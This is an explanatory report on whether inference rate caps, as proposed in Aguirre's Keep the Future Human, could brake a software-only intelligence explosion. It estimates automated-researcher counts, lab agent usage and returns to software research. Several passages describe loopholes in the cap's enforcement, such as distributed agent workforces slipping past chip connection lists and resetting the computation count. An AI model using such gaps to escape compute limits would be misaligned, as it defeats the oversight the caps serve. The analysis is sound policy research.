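# Inference rate caps as a brake on a software-only intelligence explosion

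## What are an inference rate cap and a software-only intelligence explosion?

An inference rate cap is a legal or hardware limit on how many arithmetic operations per second an AI system may perform while it runs. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposed one in *Keep the Future Human* as part of a plan to prevent runaway progress to superintelligence, by which he means AI that far outperforms even human experts working together. A software-only intelligence explosion is one way this could happen. AI systems take over AI research and develop better AI software, which then does more research, so progress keeps speeding up even without additional chips. Because the AI researchers in this loop run on computers, limiting their operating speed might slow the loop, depending largely on what the limit counts.

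### Operations, and operations per second

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication. The total number of FLOP measures how much computing a job took, while FLOP/s, the number of operations per second, measures how fast the computing goes. A computer with a limit on its FLOP/s can still perform a large total number of FLOP if it runs long enough, just as a driver who never exceeds 30 kilometres an hour can still cross a continent in a couple of weeks.

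Training one of the leading models of early 2025 took about 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, where 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. Aguirre estimates that if everyone on Earth did one calculation every five seconds without a break, they would need around a billion years to do that many. An H100, the Nvidia chip common in data centres when he wrote, performs very roughly 10^15 operations per second. Such figures can vary by a factor of ten depending on the precision of the arithmetic and the design of the chip, so he proposes counting in 16-bit operations as a standard.

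AI companies use computation for training, experiments, and inference. Training adjusts the billions or trillions of numbers inside a neural network until the network performs well. Researchers run experiments, often at small scale, to learn which ideas work before they commit to a full training run. The computation used for these experiments is called experimental compute. Inference is running a finished model to produce an output, such as a reply to a customer or a piece of code.

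People tend to overlook how much research computing goes to experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training runs took only about $500 million of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024, or a tenth. They put the share at 12% for Z.ai and 23% for MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. Most of the remainder went to experiments, generating artificial training data, and models that were never released. Final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of computing operations than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

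Inference used to come after the research was finished, but much of it is now research itself. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, and an agent-workday is eight hours of running time. Before June, the ratio was below one. It measures hours rather than output, because an agent-workday need not achieve what a person achieves in a day. These hours are AI research labour, meaning research work done by running models, and that work uses FLOP/s. An inference rate cap would limit this use of computation, which is the use outsiders know least about. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) looked for public figures on how much inference AI companies devote to research and found none.

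### The feedback loop

The mathematician I. J. Good described this kind of loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), long before today's AI systems existed. He expected that once people had built one machine more intelligent than themselves, such machines would design all the later ones. Each could design a better successor, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

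Good's machines could improve by any route, better circuits included. Sceptics later seized on the circuits: new chips take years to design and manufacture, so an explosion that waited for them could hardly be explosive. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, set that objection aside by asking what would happen if hardware stayed constant and only software improved. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, holds the number of human researchers fixed as well. That gives the present definition, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress with no growth in computing hardware or human labour. (Cunningham and colleagues keep the words "intelligence explosion" for something more extreme, capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, and call the milder case self-sustaining acceleration.)

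In each turn of the loop, AI systems working as researchers find an improvement in software, which includes the structure of the network, the training method, the data and the "scaffolding", meaning the code around a model that lets it use tools or check its own work. The improvement may let a model do research tasks it couldn't do before, or do the same tasks with fewer operations. The company then puts the improved model to work on research, so the next turn starts with a stronger workforce on the same chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) stress in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a turn can be short, because a company can redeploy better software almost immediately, while better hardware has to wait for factories.

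Suppose a cluster of chips runs 1,000 AI researchers, and the researchers discover how to do the same work with half the operations. The cluster can now run 2,000 of them, but its speed in FLOP/s has not changed, so a meter on the building would show the same reading.

Parts of this loop already exist. Chan and colleagues cite the AI company Anthropic's own figures, which show that AI systems' share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In August 2026, AI did 26% of the company's research and development work while people supervised only in broad terms, up from 1% in March. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains are not yet large enough to set off an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close.

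### Why an explosion does not simply follow

Cunningham and colleagues dispute Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. AI that can do AI research guarantees a feedback loop, but many technologies have had feedback loops. Better computer chips, for instance, run better tools for designing chips. An explosion requires a loop strong enough to overcome whatever slows it.

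Diminishing returns are the main thing that slows the loop. Researchers can find each idea only once, and they tend to find the easy ones first. Tadepalli's examples are removing duplicated text from training data scraped off the web, and discovering that developers had been getting the balance between model size and quantity of data wrong. Both were large gains that can't be repeated. The next improvement therefore usually takes more research than the last, and whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on how much more. Suppose one improvement doubles the AI workforce. If the next improvement of the same size needs three times as much research, it will take one and a half times as long as the first, and the loop is slowing down even though every researcher in it is an AI. If it needs only one and a half times as much research, it will take three quarters as long, and the loop is speeding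 up. The formal growth equation expresses this balance between a growing workforce and harder problems.

Extra researchers will also often duplicate one another's work. Chan and colleagues point to other needs that more AI labour does not meet by itself, including computing power for experiments, training data, and time for steps such as training runs, which can last three months or more. Progress is also limited by the tasks that AI cannot yet do, which Tadepalli examines by separating two kinds of improvement. In his model, if models only become more efficient to run, a company gets an enormous number of AI researchers who all wait for people to do the remaining human tasks. If they only become able to do more kinds of task, the company spreads the same limited computing power over more work, and the effective size of its AI workforce does not grow. A software-only explosion therefore requires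 both kinds of progress to be fast enough, because neither can substitute for the other.

### The cap in *Keep the Future Human*

Aguirre's plan regulates computing power rather than software, which costs almost nothing to copy and crosses borders easily. Advanced chips are expensive and scarce, and their production depends on very few companies. One Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch them, and one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, manufactures the great majority. Unlike intelligence, computation can also be measured with fairly little ambiguity once there are good rules for counting operations.

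Chapter 8 of the essay *Keep the Future Human*, "How to not build AGI", sets out two hard limits. No more than 10^27 FLOP may go into any AI output, training included, and no AI may run at more than 10^20 FLOP/s. A model over either limit would be illegal until an international agreement raised the cap. Both numbers are starting values that regulators could adjust. The first was larger than the computation behind any existing model when Aguirre chose it. Companies would also have to report their computation for any model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s. A rate of 10^18 FLOP/s corresponds to about 1,000 H100 chips running a model, so the cap of 10^20 FLOP/s corresponds to about 100,000.

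The two limits constrain total computation and the rate of computation, so the rate limit affects how soon a system can reach the total. A system running continuously at 10^20 FLOP/s performs 10^27 FLOP in ten million seconds, or about 116 days. At a tenth of that rate, it needs more than three years.

Aguirre defines the inference compute rate in an appendix. The definition starts with the total computation behind a single output of an AI system, which includes every computation that could have changed that output, including running the model, training it and preparing its data. If another AI produced some of the input, the computations behind that input count too, and so on back to the point where a human has made "a significant change to the input". The rate is the amount by which this total grows from one output to the next, divided by the time between them. For example, if a system delivers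 a result, and an hour later delivers another that took a further 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP, its rate over that hour was 10^17 FLOP/s. For one network running steadily, the rate is about the speed of the cluster it runs on.

Under this definition, a thousand automated researchers that build on one another's results are part of a single chain of computation, so a company could not escape the cap by calling them a thousand small systems. But because of the rule about human input, a laboratory where people regularly redirect the work could restart the count each time, and the definition does not specify how large a change must be to count as significant. Trial models that people look at and discard also do not count towards the computation of the model they keep, so a good deal of experimentation is not counted.

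Enforcement would rely mainly on the chips. Each AI chip can hold a secret cryptographic key that it uses to sign messages and prove its identity. Manufacturers could use these keys to build in a list of the other chips a given chip may connect to, a licence that expires after a set amount of computation, and what Aguirre calls a "speed limit", which prevents a model from running faster than an outside authority permits. He suggests enforcing the speed limit by using the list of permitted connections to restrict cluster size, or by "more sophisticated means" that he does not specify. Clusters capable of 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote "governor", who would see how much they were computing. The United States would first pause the largest training runs and then introduce a licensing system. An agreement with China and other chip-making countries would follow, with an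 agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The connection list restricts training more effectively than research labour. Training a large model requires very fast links between chips, which the list can block. AIs that do research and exchange written findings need very little bandwidth, so a workforce of them spread across many small clusters could fall under the legal definition and still evade the list.

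Aguirre's central claim is that the two limits together can "likely" prevent runaway superintelligence. He thinks a computing limit would be unlikely to stop AI at about the level of top human experts unless it were set quite low, and he relies on legal liability and licensing for AI at that level. He justifies the caps by arguing that computation is a measurable, if "very imperfect", stand-in for capability. That is a reason to expect smaller computations to produce weaker AI, but it doesn't establish how fast a feedback loop would run. In a table of the stages by which AI might improve itself, he does list the inference rate as the limiting factor for one stage, in which groups of AI systems work out better ways of organising themselves over hours to weeks. He lists the limiting factor for the last stage, fully autonomous self-improvement, as unknown.

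He concedes that better algorithms may eventually make lower limits necessary, or make the amount of computation "largely irrelevant". He cites a finding that the computation needed for a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, or a factor of ten in two and a half years. If the most capable systems followed the same trend, he writes, a computation limit would not stay useful for very long, so the international agency he proposes would have the power to lower it. Eth and Davidson, writing in the same month, warn that hardware-based regulation in general has a similar problem, because measures of computing power would quickly go out of date for the leading developers in a software explosion.

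The difficulty is greatest in the case the cap is meant for. By definition, the number of operations per second stays the same during a software-only explosion. A cap would set that number, but the feedback loop, if it runs at all, runs by getting more research out of each operation. This leaves open whether, and for how long, limiting operations per second would limit research per hour.

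## How many automated researchers would a cap allow, and would it bind today?

On plausible assumptions, a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, the level in Aguirre's plan, would let about ten million AI researchers run at once, far more than the number of human researchers that AI companies employ. But that figure is for AI that can do a researcher's whole job efficiently. Today's agents seem to use far more computing for each unit of useful research, so a company could run far fewer AI researchers under the cap now.

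### From operations per second to researchers

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An English token averages about three quarters of a word. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and the active ones are those the model uses for a given token, which in many large models is only some of them. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition, so a model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token.

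Suppose that an AI doing the work of one skilled researcher produces ten tokens a second, most of them reasoning that nobody else reads. That is roughly three times as fast as people talk, and generating them takes 2 × 10^12 operations per second. Chips sit idle much of the time while data arrives from memory. If they do useful arithmetic at 20% of their rated speed, one AI researcher occupies 10^13 FLOP/s of chip capacity, or a hundredth of an H100.

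The general formula is

N = (Z × u) / (2 × P × s)

where N is the number of researcher-equivalents, each being enough AI research labour to do the work of one skilled human. Z is the FLOP/s that the cap allows, u is the utilisation (here 0.2), P is the number of active parameters and s is the number of tokens per second that one researcher-equivalent needs. With Z at 10^20, which is about 100,000 H100 chips, N comes to ten million.

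The formula also gives the cap needed to limit the AI workforce to a chosen size. Limiting it to 1,000 researcher-equivalents would take a cap of 10^16 FLOP/s, or ten H100s. Nvidia's standard server for these chips holds eight. A cap that low would apply to small businesses and university departments, and inspectors would have to look for single cabinets of equipment instead of data centres.

Every number in the formula is uncertain, and the errors multiply. A model with a trillion active parameters that needs 100 tokens a second to match a researcher would use 100 times as much compute as the central case. One with 10 billion active parameters that needs one token a second would use a hundredth as much.

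| Cost of one researcher-equivalent | Chip capacity each | Workforce under a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s | Cap that would hold the workforce to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times cheaper | 10^11 FLOP/s | 1 billion | 10^14 FLOP/s (a tenth of an H100) |
| Central case | 10^13 FLOP/s | 10 million | 10^16 FLOP/s (10 H100s) |
| 100 times dearer | 10^15 FLOP/s | 100,000 | 10^18 FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) |

Even in the case that assumes the most compute per researcher, the cap allows 100,000 researchers. It would allow only 1,000 if each used 100 H100s, which is 10,000 times the central assumption.

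The wording of the law could also change the number of AIs allowed by a factor of five. The central case counts all the chip capacity each AI occupies, including idle time, and allows ten million. If regulators counted only the operations that chips perform, utilisation would no longer affect the calculation and the cap would allow 50 million. An AI that runs day and night also works 168 hours a week, more than four times a 40-hour human week, so ten million of them would do the weekly work of over 40 million people.

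The shakiest assumption is the ten tokens a second, which assumes that ten tokens from the AI are worth about as much as a second of a good researcher's thought. An AI that needs twenty attempts to do what a person does in one needs twenty times the tokens. If the AI can't do some part of the job at all, extra tokens don't help, and the formula gives no meaningful number for that part.

### Fast thinkers and many copies

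Aguirre wants caps partly to stop AI from "operating too quickly". He warns that superintelligent systems could run hundreds of times faster than people and could form groups much larger and more effective than any human organisation. These are different dangers, but a limit on FLOP/s restricts only the number of AIs multiplied by their speed. At the same utilisation, 10^16 FLOP/s could support a thousand AIs each running at ten tokens a second, or ten AIs each running at a thousand tokens a second.

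The proposed cap is far too high to restrict speed by itself. An AI that thinks 300 times as fast as the one in the central case would need 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, the capacity of three H100s. A cap of 10^20 FLOP/s would allow about 33,000 such AIs.

Hardware limits speed long before the cap does. A model produces tokens one at a time, each depending on the one before, and for every token the chips must read the active parameters from memory. Operators usually run many copies of a model in a batch so that the copies can share each read. To make one copy faster, they shrink the batch and spread the model over more chips, which leaves most of the arithmetic units idle. Suppose that running a copy 100 times faster cuts utilisation from 20% to 2%. Each fast copy then occupies ten H100s, and the cap allows 10,000 fast copies. Together they produce a tenth as many tokens as the ten million slow copies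 would.

Producing a token faster uses more of the allowance under a cap on chip capacity, but not under a cap on operations performed, because a token takes the same number of operations at any speed. Regulators who worry about speed would do better to cap chip capacity or to limit tokens per second directly.

If a cap did push companies towards many slow copies, some projects would take longer than they would with one fast copy, because not all research can be divided up. Suppose a project would take one researcher 100 days. A team could divide up 80 days of that work, such as trying out a long list of settings or searching a large body of code for errors. In the other 20 days of work, each step depends on the last, as when a researcher hunts for the cause of a failed training run and the result of each test determines what to try next. One AI thinking 100 times as fast as the researcher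 would finish the project in a day. A hundred AIs working at the researcher's speed would use the same number of tokens but need 20.8 days, and a million would still need about 20. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Copies would also lose time duplicating work and explaining it to one another.

A fast AI has less of an advantage over slow copies when the work is mostly waiting for experiments. If the experiments take twenty days to run, the fast AI still has to wait for the chips to finish, so the project takes about twenty days either way. Slow copies are therefore a decent substitute for a fast AI when the hard part is a series of slow experiments, but a poor one when it is a long line of reasoning.

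Estimates of how much faster thinking would help AI research vary widely. Anthropic found that its Mythos model made its employees about four times more productive, and estimated that doubling overall progress this way would take a gain about ten times larger. The AI safety group Redwood Research disputes this estimate in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Redwood argues that if the gain means each person works faster, rather than that there are more people, a 40-fold gain would much more than double progress, and guesses that about fivefold would be enough. If that guess is right, a cap that slowed each AI's thinking by a factor of five would slow progress a great deal, but the effect would be much smaller on Anthropic's estimate. Both estimates concern people using AI, and neither measures AI researchers working on their own.

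### A limit on each system or on the whole company

The effect of a 10^20 cap depends heavily on whose operations count towards it. If the cap applies to each AI system, a company can run as many systems as its chips allow. In the central case, a hundred systems, each just under the limit, could together contain a billion researcher-equivalents. Aguirre's rule about chains of computation blocks the simplest version of this workaround, except where people restart the count.

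A per-system limit also gives companies a reason to move computing to whatever the limit doesn't cover. Something similar happened at OpenAI after 7 August 2026, when it found early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. The company confined work on the model to more secure research environments. In the following week, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the training workloads it analysed fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall, so total use hardly changed. That was one week at one company, and the chips were training models rather than running AI researchers. But a per-system cap would create the same incentive, since companies could still put the restricted system's chips to use on other systems.

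A cap on a company's total inference closes that route. It leaves the company free to choose between a few fast AIs and many slow ones, and between research and paying customers. The second choice matters for a feedback loop because a company near its limit could turn customers away and give their share of inference to its automated researchers. A cap on the total would therefore reduce research only if management valued the customers more than the extra research. A separate limit on research inference would avoid this, but somebody would have to decide which uses count as research. An agent that fixes a bug in the company's software may be doing customer support or speeding up next month's experiments, and the operations look alike.

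Company totals also give companies a reason to split up, or to buy AI labour from a supplier that is below its cap. A national total would stop both within one country, but the government would then have to divide the allowance among companies. Aguirre's number, 100,000 H100s, would be too low for a national total because it is less than a single leading company's research computing in 2024. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research computing that year, which would rent about 285,000 H100s for the whole year at an assumed price of $2 an hour each.

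### How much AI labour laboratories use

OpenAI has published the most detail. At the start of 2026, the median person in its research organisation made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, median use had risen to more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and use at the 90th percentile was more than $7,000. The company counts everyone in the organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

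By October the median had reached $2,400 a day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's November report. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, up from 3.1 per human workday in mid-August. Some researchers use far more, up to $23,000 a day according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

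A fourfold rise in about two months is a doubling roughly every month. Emberson's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, found the same recent pace by fitting trend lines whose slope can change partway through. Dollar figures can mislead because researchers may be switching to more expensive models. Spending quadrupled while running time less than doubled, so an hour of agent time became roughly twice as expensive at list prices. Output tokens track computation more closely, and they grew at a similar pace. OpenAI reported that its research department's median use was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025, nearly six doublings in seven months.

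These agents are not yet researcher-equivalents. The Rundown AI reports that in October they finished, without anyone stepping in, 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Those rates were up from 23% and 13% in March, though researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate. Udinmwen reports that the agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference. In the data up to August, high-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote.

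Anthropic's figure of 26% for August, up from under 1% in February, instead measures the share of research and development work that its model Claude leads under human supervision. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how the company built the index. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model then graded the level of automation. AI was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, but did none of it entirely by itself.

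The index weights each task by how much human working time it takes, so the 26% can't be converted into FLOP/s. A task that takes a tenth of the staff's time might need very little computing from an AI, or a huge amount. Claude also graded its own work, which is a reason for caution about the exact level, though probably less so about the rise from under 1% to 26%.

There is outside evidence that the labour has some effect. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. But METR had no controlled experiment to separate AI's contribution from other causes, and readers can't check much of its reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October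 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors move faster.

A regulator would most need to know what share of a laboratory's research computing goes to running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues looked for this figure and did not find it. They list the division of research spending among people, data, experiments and inference as one of the three biggest unknowns in the economics of self-improving AI. They also treat inference compute as a possible bottleneck. If a more capable model needs plenty of inference to turn its ability into better algorithms, slow growth in inference would weaken the feedback loop. An inference rate cap would work by creating a shortage of inference.

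Recent disclosures come close to supplying the figure but don't. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes compute allocation as one of its three measurements. According to IT之家, that measurement covers one week in July and compares AI development with safety research. It doesn't separate chips that run agents from chips that run experiments. OpenAI gives hours and list prices, but not the operations behind them or the size of the models.

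### How close research comes to the cap

OpenAI's prices still give a rough upper limit on chip use. At $2 an hour for an H100, $2,400 a day rents 1,200 chip-hours, or 50 chips running day and night. If all 1,000 people in a research organisation used the median amount, they would occupy 50,000 H100s, half of what the proposed cap allows.

The real number of H100s is probably much lower, because list prices also cover profit, staff and idle capacity. If chips account for a tenth of the price, the same 1,000 people occupy 5,000 H100s, a twentieth of the cap. Heavy users raise the total, however. In August the 90th percentile was more than eleven times the median, so the average must be well above the median. A larger research organisation would raise the total further.

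A separate estimate for Anthropic is lower. IT之家 reports that the company analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August. If each decision involved reading or writing 1,000 tokens of new text, a billion in a month would need about 370 H100s on the central assumptions about model size and utilisation. A model ten times larger would need 3,700. The number of tokens per decision is a guess, and the company may have analysed only some of its agents' decisions, so this is better as a check on the order of magnitude than as an estimate of Anthropic's total.

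The price data also suggest that today's agents are far from the central case. OpenAI asked 101 people what share of their team they would give up in exchange for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40%. Taken literally, this means that six people with agents do the work of ten without them, so the agents add two thirds of a researcher per remaining person. If the agents cost $2,400 a day per person, one researcher-equivalent costs $3,600 a day. That would rent 75 H100s, or 7.5 if chips account for only a tenth of the price. A cap of 10^20 FLOP/s would then allow between about 1,300 and 13,000 researcher-equivalents, hundreds or thousands of times fewer than ten million.

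This relies heavily on a hypothetical question, but a large gap is not surprising. Agents read far more text than they write, they often fail, and they may run on models with many more than 100 billion active parameters. The gap is also a reason not to treat either number as a permanent estimate of how many researchers the cap allows. The ten million figure applies to AI that can do research well with little computing, while the smaller range applies to the agents of late 2026.

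The proposed cap would probably not constrain AI research labour at any laboratory today. A single agent uses far less computation than it allows. Even if all of a company's research agents counted as one system, most of the estimates above are well below the cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, although a large organisation near the price ceiling could exceed it. Counted as one system, OpenAI's agents would probably pass Aguirre's reporting threshold of 10^18 FLOP/s, so the company would have to report computation it does not currently disclose. A cap that also counted experiments would be much tighter, since OpenAI's research computing already exceeded 100,000 H100s in 2024.

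Companies might not stay below the cap for long. If use kept doubling every month, a company at a twentieth of the cap would reach it in a little over four months, and a company at half the cap would reach it in one. Growth can't continue at that pace for long, because after six more doublings the median researcher would use more than $150,000 of inference a day, and companies would have to take the chips from experiments or customers. But a company could still reach the cap before growth slowed.

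To restrain AI research labour today, a regulator would have to limit each company's total research inference, probably to between 10^18 and 10^19 FLOP/s. With today's agents, that limit would allow between a dozen and 1,300 researcher-equivalents. If agents used as little compute as in the central case, it would allow between 100,000 and a million.

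## How does research labour per hour become software progress?

A cap on AI research labour slows progress only to the extent that progress depends on labour. Economists model this with an equation in which better software enlarges the AI workforce, but each further improvement is harder to find. On a fixed set of chips, progress by AI researchers speeds up if each doubling of research effort brings more than one doubling of software efficiency, and slows down if it brings less. Most published estimates are close to one doubling, with margins of error that extend above and below it, so the evidence does not settle whether progress would speed up or slow down.

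### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. For AI software it reads

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the software level, meaning how much useful AI work one operation yields, and dA/dt is the rate at which it rises. R is research effort, measured as the number of researchers or researcher-equivalents working at one time. δ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

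The duplication exponent, λ, accounts for researchers repeating one another's work. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden set it at 0.6 in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), which simulates the feedback loop. At that value, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, and multiplying it by a thousand makes progress 63 times as fast.

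The idea-difficulty exponent, β, is easier to understand after dividing both sides by A, which gives the proportional growth rate g:

g = δ R^λ A^(−β)

If β is 0.5 and the team stays the same size, the growth rate falls by 29% each time software doubles, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. For steady growth, a company has to keep enlarging the team, which AI companies have done by hiring.

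When AI systems do the research, better software enlarges the team without any hiring. Research effort is then A × Z, the work each operation yields multiplied by the operations per second available for AI researchers. Putting this into the equation gives

g = δ Z^λ A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A now doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also uses up some of the easier ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if the returns to software research, r = λ/β, are above 1. During steady growth, r is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

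The table shows how many days successive doublings take if λ is 0.6 and the first one takes 30 days. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

| r | β | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 5th | 10th | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 30 | 33 | 37 | 45 | 76 | 501 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 300 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 30 | 28 | 26 | 23 | 16 | 224 |

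Ten doublings are roughly a thousandfold improvement. The three cases look similar at first, and an outside observer might need several months to tell them apart, but they end very differently. With r at 1.2, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 448 days. Real software can't improve without limit, so r would have to fall before then.

Progress can still be fast when r is below 1. In an example from Eth and Davidson, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. The example leaves out duplication, so the doublings slow down more sharply than they would with λ at 0.6.

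Nothing in the table comes from extra chips, because the equation holds Z constant, as do all the models of a software-only explosion discussed below. Freezing a company's FLOP/s at its present level would therefore impose a condition the models already assume, so progress could still accelerate. A cap that cut Z would slow each doubling but would not change r, which does not depend on Z.

### How to measure r

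Nobody has observed an AI workforce doubling itself on a fixed number of chips, so estimates of r come from human research. If software and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software divided by that of research effort. For example, if software doubles every nine months and the number of researchers doubles every twelve, r is 12/9, or about 1.3.

The most detailed data come from chess. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* presents work by Ege Erdil and colleagues on Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program. Stockfish's developers estimate how much each update improves its playing strength, and they know how much strength it gains from extra computing time. The researchers could therefore convert each update into an equivalent reduction in computation. They measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran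 on proposed changes. They estimated r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be slightly above 1.

For each of the other fields, Erdil and colleagues had much less data, only a single average rate of software improvement, which they compared with the number of people publishing relevant papers. Their central estimates of r, as Eth and Davidson report them, were 1.4 for computer vision (with a range of 0.8 to 2.4), 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Epoch AI gives the chess result more weight because the data are better. It also notes that r for the whole American economy is only about 0.25 to 0.32, so the returns to software research seem unusually high.

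In the feedback loop, the AI workforce grows when models need less computation to run or become better at research, but not all of these figures measure this. The vision estimate measures the computation needed to train a system, and the reinforcement learning estimate measures how much experience a system needs to learn. Eth and Davidson expect the efficiency of training and of running models to improve at similar rates, and think that new abilities matter more than either. They use doubling times from several fields to estimate that r is between about 1 and 4.

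Forethought tries to correct for such differences, starting from the vision estimate of 1.4. Compute saved in training can go towards a more capable model, which is worth more than extra copies of the old one, so Davidson and Houlden double the figure to 2.8. Counting improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompting and tools, raises it to 4. They then reduce it to 3 because computing for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get larger clusters for discovering new methods, and finally to 1.2 because the easiest improvements will be gone by the time AI automates research. Their range is 0.4 to 3.6. The corrections nearly triple the estimate and then cut it by 70%, and several are judgement calls, so the final 1.2 depends more on judgement than on the vision data.

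Estimates for language models are closer to the systems that matter, but the research inputs are harder to count. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) used the number of published papers as the input and obtained 1.89 for language models, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21, and 1.26 for computer vision. Paper counts miss research that companies keep secret and work that a field borrows from elsewhere. Language models, for instance, rely on a way of connecting network layers that came from image recognition.

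Tadepalli uses staff numbers at leading AI companies instead, which have grown about 2.4-fold a year. He estimates that the work AI gets from each operation has grown about 2.5-fold a year. As the continuous growth rates the equation uses, these are 0.86 and 0.92, so r is 1.07.

| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess software | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
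| Eth and Davidson | Doubling times in several fields | none given | 1–4 |
| Forethought | Computer vision, with corrections | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Papers on language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Papers on computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Running efficiency and company staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The six estimates are not fully independent, because four draw at least partly on computer vision. They also differ in how they treat experimental compute, and it is unclear how far labour can replace it. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports opposite answers to that question from two versions of the same analysis.

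All of them also extrapolate a long way, from human research teams that grew two- or threefold a year to automation that might multiply research labour by hundreds almost at once. The growth equation contains no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel. With enough researchers, it predicts any amount of progress in five minutes, even though some experiments take weeks. The equation is more believable for predicting whether a loop speeds up than for predicting what happens on its first day.

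### How fast the loop might go

Forethought starts its simulation when a company deploys AI that can do every part of AI research. It assumes that 30 AIs replace each human researcher, and that each AI is as capable as that researcher and thinks 30 times as fast. Research labour therefore rises 900-fold. Compute, including compute for experiments, stays constant from then on. The simulation's outcome then depends largely on three numbers.

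The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves as soon as the AIs take over. Forethought uses a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. The gain is far smaller than the 900-fold rise in labour because the AIs duplicate work and share the same computing for experiments. In a simple version of the calculation, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast, and having each of them think 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5, for a total speed-up of about 15. Survey answers from five AI researchers imply about 10. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median partly because less capable AI will already have found some of the easy improvements.

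In this calculation, faster thinking helps more than extra researchers because it avoids duplicated work. A company near a cap would therefore prefer faster researchers to more researchers if both options used the same amount of computing.

The second number is r, with the median of 1.2 and the range given above. The third is the distance to the limits of software, meaning how much more efficient training could become before no improvements remain. Forethought puts this at 6 to 16 factors of ten. It assumes that the first AI able to automate research takes about 10^28 FLOP to train, whereas the brain uses perhaps 10^24 over the years a person spends learning. Allowing for uncertainty, that leaves 2 to 6 factors of ten before AI learns as efficiently as people do. Davidson and Houlden add 4 to 10 more for data and learning methods better than the brain's, and admit that this involves a lot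 of guesswork. In the simulation, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit.

Forethought ran the simulation many times with different values. At least three years of AI progress happened within one year in about 60% of runs, and within four months in about 40%. At least ten years of progress happened within one year in about 20% of runs, and within four months in about 10%. A "year of progress" means the progress that better software and more hardware together recently produced in a year. Forethought attributes half of that progress to each, so achieving three years of progress in one year through software alone requires software to improve six times as fast as before.

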